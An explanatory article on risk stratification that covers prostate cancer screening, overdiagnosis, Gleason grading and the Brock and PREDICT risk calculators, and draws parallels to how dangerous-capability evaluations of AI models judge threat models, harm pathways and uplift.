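# Risk stratification: telling indolent findings from dangerous ones in medicine and in AI evaluation

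## What makes a finding indolent or dangerous?

Risk stratification sorts detected findings into classes by the probability that each will cause harm. It matters most in screening, where doctors test people who have no symptoms. Screening detects many real abnormalities, but some are indolent, meaning they would cause neither symptoms nor death in the person's lifetime if left alone. An indolent finding may look much like a deadly one when it is first detected.

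Testing AI models may involve a similar difficulty. Developers and government institutes test models for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks, but a model may really have such an ability without it ever leading to harm. The medical terms come first because medicine has studied its version of the problem for longer, and a large European trial of prostate cancer screening now has 23 years of follow-up.

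### Detection, prognosis and utility

Any suspicious finding raises three questions, and answering one does not answer the others. The first, detection, is whether the lesion (an area of abnormal tissue) is really there. The second, prognosis, is whether it will progress to symptoms or death. The third, utility, is whether treating it will leave the patient better off than leaving it alone.

In prostate cancer screening, the three are clearly separate. Screening starts with a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that prostate cells make. Andrew Wolf, a lead author of the newest American guideline, explains in NDTV's *New Prostate Cancer Screening Guidelines Recommend Testing Men* (2026) that cancer can raise the level of PSA, but so can other conditions. A man with a raised level may therefore have a biopsy, in which a doctor takes small samples of the prostate and a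 pathologist looks for cancer under a microscope. If the pathologist finds cancer, detection is complete, but the prognosis is still uncertain. *Addressing overdiagnosis and overtreatment in cancer* (Esserman, Thompson and colleagues, 2014) points out that doctors use the word "cancer" for everything from indolent to fast-growing lesions. Pathologists narrow the range by grading how abnormal the tissue looks on the Gleason scale.

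Even a correct prognosis does not show whether early detection will help the patient. It does not help if the tumour has already spread by the time doctors find it, or if treatment would work just as well after symptoms appear. Treatment also does damage. In STV News' *Prostate cancer screening only for 'few thousand' high-risk men*, Professor Richards explained the UK screening committee's decision by saying that doctors still cannot reliably tell which detected prostate cancers need treatment, and that the treatments can cause long-lasting harm.

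### False positives and overdiagnosis

Welch and Black (2010), in *Overdiagnosis in Cancer*, define overdiagnosis as the diagnosis of a condition that would otherwise not go on to cause symptoms or death. They warn against confusing it with a false positive, a positive test in a person who turns out not to have cancer. An overdiagnosed patient does have a tumour that meets the pathological criteria for cancer.

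Jennifer Pillay and colleagues reviewed 13 randomised trials with 792,034 participants for the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. *PSA Screening at 20 Years* (McCrear, 2026) reports their 20-year estimates for 1,000 men invited to have a PSA test every two to four years, starting between the ages of 55 and 69, compared with men who are not invited.

| Result per 1,000 men invited | Number of men | Is there a cancer? | Would it have caused harm if left alone? |
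|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | about 150 | No | There is nothing to progress |
| Overdiagnosis | about 20 | Yes | No |
| Metastatic cancer avoided | about 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Death from prostate cancer avoided | about 2 | Yes | Yes |

The rows overlap, so they can't be summed. A man who avoids death from prostate cancer will usually have avoided metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread to other parts of the body) too, and a man with a false positive one year can receive a correct diagnosis some years later. HealthDay's *Review Suggests Benefit for Invitations to PSA Screening at 55 to 69* (2026) gives the same figures as minimums, such as at least 2 deaths and at least 20 overdiagnosed men. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence for all four as moderate.

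A false positive ends when further tests find no cancer. The man has had a fright and perhaps a biopsy, but Welch and Black describe the effect as largely transitory. The effects of overdiagnosis can last for life. Nobody can tell at the time of diagnosis which patients are overdiagnosed, so doctors tend to treat everyone with the diagnosis.

False positives and overdiagnosis also need different remedies. A blood test that responded only to cancer would reduce the 150 false positives, but not the 20 overdiagnoses, because those results are already correct. A more sensitive test might well increase overdiagnosis. To reduce it while still preventing the same deaths, doctors need better prognosis.

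Overdiagnosis can be identified in a single patient only if he goes untreated and then dies of something else. In a population, it can show up as a rise in diagnoses while deaths hold steady. Researchers writing in The Conversation proposed a quicker check for new tests, made up of five questions: whether the test could produce more diagnoses, whether it does, whether the extra patients have milder or harmless disease, whether more people are treated, and whether the harms of that treatment might outweigh the benefits. The questions move from detection to prognosis to utility, and the early ones can be easy to answer even when nobody has data on the last.

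### Why some cancers never cause harm

Some cancers stop growing, and some shrink. Welch and Black list several mechanisms: a tumour can outgrow its blood supply, the immune system can contain it, or it may not be very aggressive. The clearest cases they cite come from outside the prostate. Researchers measured 53 kidney tumours on repeated scans before surgery and found that seven had regressed. In Japan, national screening had more than doubled the number of children diagnosed with neuroblastoma, a rare childhood cancer. Doctors there offered 17 couples the option of watching their infant's small tumour instead of treating it. Eleven accepted, and all eleven tumours regressed.

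Other cancers progress, but so slowly that the patient dies of something else first, which epidemiologists call a competing cause of death. Whether a cancer is indolent in this sense depends on the tumour's size when doctors find it, its growth rate, and the patient's risk of dying from other causes. Let *S* be the time from detection until the tumour would cause symptoms, and *D* the time until the patient would die of another cause. The finding is indolent if *S* is greater than *D*, and dangerous if *S* is smaller. For a tumour that never progresses, *S* is infinite.

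Suppose a tumour needs 12 years to cause symptoms. It is dangerous in a man of 58 who would otherwise live to 85, because he has 27 years left. The same tumour is indolent in a man of 80 who will die of heart disease at 86, because he has only 6. Whether a tumour is dangerous therefore depends partly on the patient. Even a fast-growing cancer can be an indolent finding if doctors catch it when it is very small or if the patient has little time left. Doctors don't know *S* or *D* for an individual patient, so they can only give him a probability.

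Autopsies indicate how common indolent prostate cancer is. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Prostate Cancer Screening and Treatment* (2026), pathologists have found the disease in 20% of men aged 50 to 59 who died of other causes. For men over 60, Welch and Black put the proportion at 30% to 70%. They compare this reservoir of undetected disease, *a*, with the lifetime risk of death or metastatic disease from prostate cancer, *b*, which is about 4%. If doctors found every cancer in the reservoir, the overdiagnosed share would be (*a* − *b*)/*a*, which is 87% with the low figure for *a* and 94% with the high one.

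The range is wide, partly because pathologists differ in how many slices of tissue they examine and in how small an abnormality they will call cancer. Either way, a perfect test for prostate cancer, given to all men over 60, would mostly find tumours that needed no treatment.

### Deaths averted and extra diagnoses in the European trial

Screening in practice finds only part of the reservoir. The best evidence on its effects comes from the European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer (ERSPC), which between 1993 and 2003 randomly assigned 162,236 men aged 55 to 69, in eight countries, either to repeated offers of PSA testing or to a control group that was not invited. *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and colleagues, 2025) reports that after a median of 23 years, mortality from prostate cancer was 13% lower in the screening group. The absolute difference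 was 0.22 percentage points, or one prostate cancer death averted for every 456 men invited (95% confidence interval 306 to 943).

Welch and Black explain how a randomised trial can also measure overdiagnosis. At first the screening group will always have more cancers, because screening brings diagnoses forward. If all the extra cancers were going to progress, the control group would catch up over the years as its men developed symptoms. An excess that persists long after screening has stopped is the best evidence of overdiagnosis.

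In the first ERSPC results, from 2009, screening found an excess of 34 cancers per 1,000 men. Welch and Black used that figure to calculate that about 60% of the cancers found by PSA testing were overdiagnosed, but they conceded that the follow-up might be too short. It was too short, as the excess had fallen to 27 per 1,000 by 23 years, according to ecancer's *Long term European study confirms PSA screening saves lives*. The benefit also grew, from 7 fewer deaths per 10,000 men in the first results to 22 fewer in the latest, according to NEJM Clinician.

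The 2009 figures work out to roughly 49 extra diagnoses for each death averted. Roobol and colleagues give 18 at 16 years and 12 at 23 years (95% confidence interval 8 to 26). An early estimate of how many of these findings were indolent would therefore have been much too high. However, the screened group still has more diagnoses than the control group. Half of the men were over 60 when they joined, and the survivors among them are now well into their eighties, so the control group has little time left to catch up.

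The trial's biopsy and mortality figures are also easy to misread. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 24% of cases. The other 76% were false positives, and overdiagnosis can only occur among the 24%. The ASCO Post's *Extended ERSPC Analysis Demonstrates Long-Term Mortality Benefit of PSA Screening* treats the 24% figure itself as a sign of overdiagnosis. By 23 years, prostate cancer had killed 1.4% of the men in the screening group and 1.6% of the controls, so about seven in eight of the deaths expected without screening still occurred.

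In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a systematic review and meta-analysis looking at PSA-based screening*, the epidemiologist Mieke van Hemelrijck notes that much of the trial evidence predates the widespread use of MRI scans to decide who needs a biopsy. The urologist Prabhakar Rajan adds that where the trials recorded ethnicity, the participants were mostly European, which limits how far the results apply to Black men, whose risk is higher.

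Sources disagree about how much MRI changes the balance between overdiagnosis and lives saved in prostate cancer screening. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises British ministers, estimated that 10 men are overdiagnosed and 6 overtreated for every life saved. *Decision to deny prostate cancer screening based on flawed economic model*, from the charity Prostate Cancer Research, argues that overdiagnosis is markedly lower when an MRI scan guides the diagnosis.

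American and British advisers have drawn opposite conclusions. The American Cancer Society (2026) now recommends regular PSA testing, every two years from age 50 to 69 for men at average risk. It leaves the choice open from 70 to 74 and advises against screening after that. More than two-thirds of the men who die of prostate cancer are over 75, but a tumour that screening first finds at that age has less time to do harm.

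Cancer Research UK's *UK NSC recommends targeted prostate cancer screening* (2026) reports that the UK committee recommended screening only for men aged 45 to 61 who have both a harmful change in the BRCA2 gene and a family history of certain cancers. This small group has a higher risk of fast-growing disease. Both sides of the screening debate agree that PSA testing and biopsy find cancer, but they disagree about prognosis and utility.

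### The terms of AI evaluation

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as finding an exploitable flaw in software. The result depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to draw out the model's full ability. With poor elicitation, testers can miss an ability that a determined user would later find.

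A threat model is a description of who could cause which harm, by what steps, with what resources and against what defences. It might describe a small criminal group that wants to extort money from a hospital by locking its files. The harm pathway is the sequence of steps in the threat model that must all succeed for the harm to occur. Here the group has to get into the hospital's network, take over an administrator's account, reach the machines that hold the records, escape notice while doing so, and lock both the files and the backups.

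The bottleneck is the step that most limits the actor's chance of success. Because every step has to succeed, the chance of completing the whole pathway cannot exceed the chance of passing the bottleneck. If the group escapes the hospital's monitoring one time in twenty, it will complete at most one attack in twenty, however skilled it is at the other steps.

Uplift is how much an AI model increases an actor's success compared with existing tools. If a group succeeds in 10% of its attempts with existing tools and would succeed in 25% with a model's help, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Safeguards are measures that limit the misuse of a capability, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, or restricting access to it.

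A dangerous-capability evaluation can show that a model has a worrying ability without showing whether anyone could use it to cause the harm in question. How could we tell which detected abilities can complete a pathway to harm?

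## How does a Gleason grade predict what a tumour will do?

Doctors rely heavily on the Gleason grade, which a pathologist assigns by eye, to tell dangerous prostate cancers from indolent ones. Donald Gleason, chief of pathology at the Veterans' Hospital in Minnesota, devised the system from a 1959–1964 study of 270 men with the disease. Pathologists have since revised his rules several times, but Gordetsky and Epstein (2016), in *Grading of prostatic adenocarcinoma*, still call the Gleason score the most powerful predictor of how the disease will develop.

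### Patterns, scores and Grade Groups

A healthy prostate contains many small glands, each a ring of cells around a hollow centre. Cancer disrupts this arrangement, and Gleason sorted the results into five patterns, from 1 (closest to normal) to 5 (hardly any glands left). Pathologists now use only patterns 3, 4 and 5 on a biopsy. In pattern 3, the glands vary in size and may branch, but each is well formed and separate enough to draw a circle around. In pattern 4, the glands are poorly formed, fused with their neighbours or cribriform (filled with cells except for several holes, like a sieve). In pattern 5, the cells lie in solid sheets, in cords or on their own.

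Most tumours contain two patterns, so Gleason added the numbers of the two most common ones to get a score between 2 and 10. If there is only one pattern, its number counts twice, so a tumour made up entirely of pattern 3 scores 3 + 3 = 6.

The rule for needle biopsies has since changed. Pathologists now add the most common pattern to the highest one, even if the highest covers very little of the sample. Suppose 60% of the cancer in a biopsy is pattern 3, 35% is pattern 4 and 5% is pattern 5. The score is 3 + 5 = 8, even though pattern 4 is more common than pattern 5. Gordetsky and Epstein explain that a needle samples the prostate more or less at random, so a small amount of high-grade cancer in the sample probably means there is more elsewhere.

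In 1994, pathologists gave 22.3% of biopsies a score of 2 to 4. Biopsy scores now start at 6 because pathologists could not assign patterns 1 and 2 consistently, and because nearly all the tumours that scored 2 to 5 on a biopsy received a higher grade after surgeons removed them. Some of the tumours that Gleason scored 1 + 1 = 2 were probably adenosis, a benign growth that later staining methods can identify.

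A Gleason score of 6 out of 10 is the lowest available, but a man who receives it may well think that his tumour is moderately aggressive. Partly for this reason, a group at Johns Hopkins Hospital proposed five Grade Groups in 2013. A score of 6 or less is Grade Group 1, 3 + 4 is Grade Group 2, 4 + 3 is Grade Group 3, 8 is Grade Group 4, and 9 or 10 is Grade Group 5.

The new groups also separate two kinds of tumour with the same score. For example, two men may have biopsies that contain only patterns 3 and 4. If 70% of the first man's cancer is pattern 3, his score is 3 + 4 = 7, which is Grade Group 2. If 70% of the second man's cancer is pattern 4, his score is 4 + 3 = 7, which is Grade Group 3. Older risk schemes put both men in the same intermediate class.

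### Evidence that higher grades do more harm

In Gleason's original 270 men, deaths from prostate cancer rose steadily with the score. A later study, *20-Year Outcomes Following Conservative Management of Clinically Localized Prostate Cancer* by Albertsen, Hanley and Fine, followed 767 Connecticut men for much longer, a median of 24 years. The men were diagnosed between 1971 and 1984, at ages 55 to 74. None had radiation or curative surgery, though 42% started hormone treatment within six months. One pathologist regraded the original slides without knowing the patients' outcomes.

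| Gleason score | Men | Died of prostate cancer | Died of other known causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 | 138 | 7% | 75% |
| 5 | 118 | 14% | 73% |
| 6 | 294 | 27% | 64% |
| 7 | 137 | 45% | 51% |
| 8–10 | 80 | 66% | 30% |

The risk of dying from the cancer rises with each step in the score, but even at a score of 7 slightly more men died of something else. Age also had a large effect. In *Competing Risk Analysis of Men Aged 55 to 74 Years at Diagnosis*, an earlier analysis of the same men, Albertsen, Hanley and colleagues (1998) estimated that a man with a score of 7 had a 70% chance of dying from prostate cancer within 15 years if he was diagnosed at 55 to 59. The chance was 42% if he was diagnosed at 70 to 74, because other diseases were more likely to kill him first. The estimate for the younger men is shaky because only eight of them had a score of 7.

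These death rates are probably too high for patients today, and Albertsen and colleagues describe them as likely overestimates. Doctors diagnosed the men before PSA testing came into use, and many never had a full check for metastases, so some of the cancers had probably already spread beyond the prostate. The ranking of the scores by risk is more reliable than the percentages.

The main validation of the Grade Groups used a different outcome, biochemical recurrence, which means that PSA rises again after treatment. In *A Contemporary Prostate Cancer Grading System*, Epstein, Zelefsky and colleagues (2015) tested the groups on 20,845 men who had had their prostates removed at five centres in the United States and Sweden. After this surgery, there should be almost no PSA in the blood. *Inter-observer variability of cribriform architecture and percent Gleason pattern 4 in prostate cancer* gives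 a typical definition of recurrence as a PSA level of at least 0.2 nanograms per millilitre on two tests at least three months apart.

Researchers can measure recurrence much sooner than death, but after PSA returns, the disease may take another 10 to 15 years to progress, and the man may die of something else in the meantime. Berney, Beltran and colleagues pointed out in *Validation of a contemporary prostate cancer grading system using prostate cancer death as outcome* that nobody had yet validated the groups against deaths in men graded by biopsy.

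*Early experience with targeted and combination biopsies in prostate cancer work-up* gives Danish figures on such deaths. The table lists them beside the recurrence rates from the main validation. The two columns describe different patients, and the grades come from the whole prostate in the first column and from needle biopsies in the second.

| Grade Group | Gleason score | PSA recurrence within 5 years of surgery | Death from prostate cancer within 6 years of biopsy |
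|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 or less | 4% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 3 + 4 | 12% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 4 + 3 | 37% | 12% |
| 4 | 8 | 52% | 18% |
| 5 | 9–10 | 74% | 33% |

Both outcomes become more common with each group. Both are about three times as common in Grade Group 3 as in Grade Group 2, so the order of the two patterns in a score of 7 matters a great deal. Swanson, Trevathan and colleagues (2020) found that deaths from prostate cancer rose similarly, from 2% in Grade Group 1 to 44% in Grade Group 5.

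A grade still leaves much of the variation between patients unexplained. *Alternative prostate cancer grading systems* reports a c-index of 0.718 for how well the Grade Groups ranked 1,064 surgical patients by their risk of recurrence. The c-index is roughly the share of patient pairs in which the man with the higher grade relapses first. A random ranking would score 0.5 and a perfect one 1.

### Disagreement between pathologists

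Two pathologists can give the same slide different grades. Much of the disagreement is between patterns 3 and 4, because a small, well-formed gland can look poorly formed if the slice cuts it at an angle. Pathologists also often miss pattern 5.

In CAP Today's *Experts debate the pros and cons of a 'noncancer' nomenclature change* (2025), the pathologist Rajal Shah calls the threshold between Grade Groups 1 and 2 "often blurry". His colleague Ming Zhou says it is not uncommon for pathologists to raise a tumour to Grade Group 2 because of a few poorly formed glands. The patient can then lose the option of active surveillance, in which doctors monitor a low-risk tumour and treat it only if set triggers are met. The consequences of a grade may also influence how pathologists assign it. When the Genitourinary Pathology Society surveyed its members about a proposal to stop calling Grade Group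 1 "cancer", 74% were concerned that pathologists would overgrade borderline tumours to avoid lawsuits.

A small disagreement between pathologists can greatly change a patient's predicted risk, because the Grade Groups divide a continuous range into steps. If one pathologist estimates that pattern 4 makes up 45% of a tumour and another says 55%, the first will report Grade Group 2 and the second Grade Group 3. The average recurrence rate is 12% for Group 2 and 37% for Group 3, and the tumour's real risk probably lies somewhere in between. One alternative system, IQ-Gleason, avoids these steps by scoring the percentage of patterns 4 and 5 directly. Its c-index in the same 1,064 patients was 0.743, only slightly better than that of the Grade Groups, and it still depends on a pathologist's estimate.

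Albertsen and colleagues avoided the problem by having one referee grade every slide. This made the comparison between scores fairer, but in practice a patient's grade comes from whichever pathologist reads his biopsy, and that grade may predict his outcome less well than the referee's would.

### Grade drift and the Will Rogers phenomenon

Pathologists have also moved the line between patterns on purpose. Gleason counted round, regular cribriform glands as pattern 3. Later studies linked them to metastasis and death, so pathologists now put all cribriform glands in pattern 4. Changes to the rules can raise many patients' grades. In *Race, tumor location, and disease progression among low‐risk prostate cancer patients*, a pathologist used the 2014 rules to regrade prostates removed years before, and moved 200 patients (36%) from a score of 6 to a higher one.

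Such a change can raise the survival rate in every class without helping any patient. Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after the American humorist, who is said to have joked that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states.

In a hypothetical group of 200 men, the old grading rules class 100 tumours as low-grade and 100 as high-grade. Ten men in the low-grade class and 50 in the high-grade class die of their cancer. New rules then move 20 men from the low-grade class to the high-grade class, including 6 of the 10 who die.

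| | Low grade | High grade | All men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 10 of 100 die (10%) | 50 of 100 die (50%) | 60 of 200 die (30%) |
| New rules | 4 of 80 die (5%) | 56 of 120 die (47%) | 60 of 200 die (30%) |

Death rates fall in both classes, yet the same 60 men die. This happens whenever the risk of the men who move is above the average for the class they leave and below the average for the class they join. Here their risk is 30%, between 10% and 50%.

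The error grows if someone uses old death rates to judge new patients. Applying the old rates to the new classes gives 8 expected deaths among the 80 low-grade men and 60 among the 120 high-grade men, or 68 in all. Only 60 die, so care seems to have cut mortality by 12%. UConn Health describes a real example from Albertsen's research, in which prostate cancer mortality appeared 28% lower than standardised historical rates even though the number of deaths had not changed.

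Regrading can make some classes look better and others worse. In *Prognostic Value of the New Prostate Cancer International Society of Urological Pathology Grade Groups*, researchers graded the same surgical patients, with 145 recurrences among them, under both the old and new rules. Under the new rules, the recurrence rate fell from 9.2% to 5.9% in the lowest class but rose from 18.8% to 23.1% in the next. The lowest class became purer, which helps prognosis.

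The same Gleason grade means different things in different decades. In the Connecticut study, 27% of the men with a score of 6 died of prostate cancer, but many of those tumours would score 7 today, so that figure does not give the risk for a man now in Grade Group 1.

### What the needles miss

Even a pathologist who grades every slide correctly can grade only the tissue on the slide. American urologists usually take 10 to 12 thin cores from the prostate, leaving the rest unexamined. Many prostates contain more than one tumour. Gordetsky and Epstein describe a prostate with a large nodule that has a Gleason score of 6 and a smaller one that has a score of 8. The patient's outlook depends on the smaller nodule, but if the needles hit only the larger one, the pathologist will report Grade Group 1.

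A biopsy can easily miss a dangerous nodule. If each of 12 needles independently had a 10% chance of hitting it, the probability that all of them would miss is 0.9 to the power of 12, or 28%. In practice, urologists spread the needles out and may use MRI to aim some of them, so the true probability varies between patients.

After a surgeon removes the prostate, the pathologist can compare the biopsy grade with the grade of the whole tumour. Estimates of how often the two differ vary widely. Gordetsky and Epstein say that about 20% of men with Grade Group 1 on biopsy have higher-grade cancer that the needles missed. *Intermediate risk prostate tumors contain lethal subtypes* cites a 2024 study by Liss and colleagues in which 67% moved up to Grade Group 2 or higher after surgery.

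Mass General Brigham's *Study finds one in twelve patients labeled as having benign results had high risk prostate cancer* reports a much lower figure. It covered 10,228 men with Grade Group 1 on biopsy who later had surgery. Of those who had an ultrasound-guided biopsy, 10.3% had adverse pathology, meaning a higher-grade tumour or cancer in the lymph nodes. The figure was 7.9% when MRI was added.

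Part of the gap probably comes from what the researchers counted. Liss and colleagues included any move to Grade Group 2, while the title of the Mass General Brigham report refers to high-risk cancer. Surgeons also don't operate on every man in Grade Group 1, and those they do operate on may have had other worrying signs, so neither figure applies directly to a man who has just had his biopsy result.

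Biopsies can also make a tumour look worse than it is. *Clinical value of intraoperative frozen section examination-assisted strategy in prostate biopsy* describes two small groups of patients, 154 men in all. After surgery, the score was higher for 39 of them and lower for 25.

The difference between a biopsy grade and a whole-tumour grade is clearest at the lowest grade. Shah cites a study of more than 14,000 removed prostates in which pathologists found only Grade Group 1 cancer. None of the men died of the disease or had cancer in their lymph nodes. But Shah adds that a biopsy cannot rule out a higher grade elsewhere in the prostate. Among patients graded under both sets of rules, PSA returned in 5.9% of those whose whole prostate was graded as Grade Group 1, but in 13.7% of those whose biopsy was. A biopsy grade is an estimate from a small sample, so it can differ from the tumour's true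 grade even when the pathologist reads the sample perfectly.

### Grade Group 1 with other signs of risk

Other measurements can show which low biopsy grades to distrust. Neal Patel of Weill Cornell Medicine and colleagues used American cancer registry data to study 117,162 men with Grade Group 1 on biopsy and no sign of spread. They sorted the men into the National Comprehensive Cancer Network's risk groups, which combine grade with PSA and tumour stage. According to HealthDay's *About one in six men with grade group 1 prostate cancer has intermediate, high-risk disease* (2025), 9% had favourable intermediate-risk disease, 3% unfavourable intermediate-risk disease and 4% high-risk disease.

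Together these make up 16%, or about one man in six. Their PSA level or stage put them in a higher risk group despite their low grade, but that doesn't establish that they had hidden aggressive tumours. Among men in the high-risk group who had surgery, 60% had adverse pathology. This figure doesn't cover men who didn't have an operation.

The men in the higher risk groups were also more likely to die of prostate cancer than the low-risk men with the same grade. OncoDaily (2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that some of these higher-risk men fared about as well as men with higher-grade, intermediate-risk cancer, whom doctors often treat. The ASCO Post's *Prostate cancer one in six grade group 1 cases linked to higher risk disease* notes that the diagnoses date from 2010 to 2020, which is recent for a disease that can take 20 years to kill.

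Bashir Al Hussein, a senior author of the study, attributes part of the problem to sampling. He says many men with Grade Group 1 on biopsy have more aggressive disease, even when doctors use MRI to aim the needles (Allerton, 2025, *Should Grade Group 1 Be Called Cancer?*). A high PSA level can point to cancer that the needles missed.

Among men with higher grades, risk also varies with PSA and the number of cores that contain cancer. *Adaption of the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center Nomograms for the Prediction of Prostate Cancer–specific Death in Sweden* compares two men in their late sixties with scores of 4 + 3. One had a PSA of 0.5 and cancer in 1 of 12 cores, and the other had a PSA of 11 and cancer in all 12. A model combining these measurements estimated the 10-year risk of dying from prostate cancer at 0.47% for the first man and 19% for the second.

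## How does a risk calculator turn measurements into a probability?

A risk calculator is a formula that combines several measurements, such as Gleason score and PSA level, into one probability for one patient. To build it, researchers start with a group of past patients (a cohort) whose outcomes they already know. They choose measurements that might predict the outcome, called predictors, and use regression, a statistical method, to work out how much weight to give each one. They cannot fit the weights without known outcomes, which is one reason the probability of harm from AI misuse is so much harder to calculate. They then test the formula on different patients, because it may have captured patterns specific to the original cohort.

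### A worked case: the Brock model for lung nodules

CT scans of people who smoke heavily often show nodules, small spots in the lung that are mostly harmless. In *Probability of Cancer in Pulmonary Nodules Detected on First Screening CT*, McWilliams, Tammemägi and colleagues (2013) looked for features that predict which nodules are cancer. Their main cohort, from the Pan-Canadian Early Detection of Lung Cancer Study, included 1,871 people with 7,008 nodules. Doctors call the resulting model the PanCan model, after the study, or the Brock model, after the Canadian university where it was developed.

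The model uses logistic regression, which suits outcomes that either happen or don't. The calculation has two steps:

*x* = α + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ

*p* = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

Each X is a measurement and each β is its weight. The intercept, α, is the starting value to which the weighted measurements are added. The sum *x* can be any number, and the second step converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. Statisticians call *x* the log-odds because it is the natural logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*).

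*External validation and recalibration of the Brock model* (Winter, Aberle and Hsu, 2019) gives the full set of weights. The table applies them to a hypothetical 67-year-old woman with emphysema and two nodules. The nodule being assessed is solid, 10 mm across, spiculated (spiky-edged) and in the upper part of the lung.

| Predictor and weight | This patient | Added to *x* |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | – | −6.7892 |
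| Age: 0.0287 × (age − 62) | 67 | +0.1435 |
| Female: 0.6011 | Yes | +0.6011 |
| Family history of lung cancer: 0.2961 | No | 0 |
| Emphysema: 0.2953 | Yes | +0.2953 |
| Part-solid: 0.377; non-solid: −0.1276 | Solid | 0 |
| Upper lobe: 0.6581 | Yes | +0.6581 |
| Number of nodules: −0.0824 × (number − 4) | 2 | +0.1648 |
| Spiculation: 0.7729 | Yes | +0.7729 |
| Size: −5.3854 × [(mm/10)^−0.5 − 1.58114] | 10 mm | +3.1297 |
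| **Total** | | **−1.0238** |

The probability is e^−1.0238 / (1 + e^−1.0238), or 26%. It would be 14% if the nodule had smooth edges, and 3.7% if the nodule were spiculated but only 5 mm across.

Size matters most, but each additional millimetre adds less as the nodule grows. Growing from 5 to 10 mm adds 2.23 to *x*, and growing from 10 to 15 mm adds 0.99. The main text of Winter and colleagues misprints the size term, with a plus sign where there should be a minus. *Efficiency of pulmonary nodule risk scoring systems in Turkish population* has the correct sign.

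The Brock model's 26% is the probability that the nodule is cancer, not the probability that the cancer will kill her or even ever cause symptoms. The researchers recorded whether each nodule turned out to be malignant, so an indolent cancer counted the same as a lethal one.

The model also has no term for growth. *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol*, which explains the approach of Australia's national lung screening programme, therefore restricts the model to people without an earlier scan for comparison. A growing nodule can be dangerous despite a low score. *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* describes 130 patients who had nodules on at least two scans and were later diagnosed with lung cancer. On the second scan, 39% of them had a Brock score below 10%. Because everyone in the study had cancer, that figure does not show how many people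 with low scores stay healthy. The Australian rule would also have ruled out using the model on these second scans.

### PREDICT Prostate: two causes of death, with and without treatment

PREDICT *Prostate* is used at a later stage than the Brock model, after cancer has been diagnosed. For a man whose prostate cancer has not spread, it estimates the chances of dying from the cancer and from other causes within 10 or 15 years. Thurtle, Greenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Individual prognosis at diagnosis in nonmetastatic prostate cancer*, built it from the records of 10,089 men in eastern England. By the end of follow-up, 1,202 had died of prostate cancer and 2,627 of other causes.

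Thurtle and colleagues used the Cox model, a survival model in which each man contributes information for as long as researchers follow him. Logistic regression would suit these data badly because it requires everyone's outcome at the same point in time, and about 60% of the men had neither died nor been followed for the full 15 years. The Cox model estimates the hazard, the rate of death at a given moment among those still alive. Each predictor multiplies the hazard by a fixed amount, the hazard ratio.

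One Cox model estimated the hazard of death from prostate cancer, and another estimated the hazard of death from other causes. Compared with Grade Group 1, Grade Group 2 multiplied the hazard of prostate cancer death by 1.32 and Grade Group 5 multiplied it by 3.93. PSA, tumour stage and age were also predictors in this model. In the model for other deaths, each extra year of age multiplied the hazard by 1.13, and having another serious illness multiplied it by 1.89.

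The calculator then has to allow for competing causes of death. Let H₁ be the risk of death from the cancer if nothing else could kill him, and H₂ the risk of death from other causes if the cancer could not. His overall risk of death is then

R = 1 − (1 − H₁)(1 − H₂)

The calculator divides R between the two causes in proportion to H₁ and H₂. Surgery or radiotherapy had a hazard ratio of 0.50 for prostate cancer death. Suppose H₁ is 19% and H₂ is 40% without treatment. Halving the hazard means taking the square root of the survival probability, so survival rises from 81% to 90% and H₁ falls to 10%.

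| | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Dies of prostate cancer | 16.6% | 9.2% |
| Dies of another cause | 34.8% | 36.8% |
| Dies of any cause | 51.4% | 46.0% |

Treatment prevents 7.4 prostate cancer deaths per 100 such men, but 2 of the men it saves die of something else within the period. The gain would be smaller for an older man with a higher H₂.

The treatment column is less reliable than the rest because doctors chose who received each treatment rather than assigning it at random. Men on hormone therapy alone had 2.48 times the hazard of men whom doctors only monitored. This is probably because doctors gave hormones to men whose disease was worse than the recorded measurements showed, not because the hormones more than doubled the death rate. Surgery and radiotherapy could likewise look better than they are if doctors offered them to fitter patients. The figures for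 untreated men are more reliable because the cohort included 1,997 men on conservative management, only 114 of whom later switched to surgery or radiotherapy.

### Ranking well with the wrong probabilities

Researchers judge a calculator on two separate properties, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well it ranks patients who have the outcome above those who don't. The usual measure is the c-index, which equals the area under the curve (AUC) when the outcome is yes-or-no. Many medical papers report the AUC instead. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives 200 people a 10% risk, about 20 of them will have the outcome.

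A calculator can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose 1,000 lesions fall into three groups and two scores rate them as follows.

| Lesions | Number that progress | Actual risk | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 12 | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| 200 | 12 | 6% | 6% | 12% |
| 200 | 76 | 38% | 38% | 76% |

Both scores put the lesions in the same order, so both have a c-index of 0.84. But Score B predicts that 200 lesions will progress, and only 100 do. A patient in the bottom row who hears that his risk is 76% may well choose an operation he would have refused at 38%.

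Researchers also neglect calibration more often than discrimination. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, call it the Achilles heel of predictive analytics. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery, reports that calibration is the measure most often missing from studies of machine-learning models, even from some that claim external validation. In lung nodule research, Winter and colleagues list ten earlier studies that tested the Brock model on new patients, and only four reported both calibration and discrimination.

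Thurtle and colleagues tested PREDICT *Prostate* on 3,026 of the English men, whom they had set aside at random. The model discriminated well, with a c-index of 0.84 for prostate cancer death. It also discriminated better than three standard risk schemes, although the registry lacked some of the detail those schemes need.

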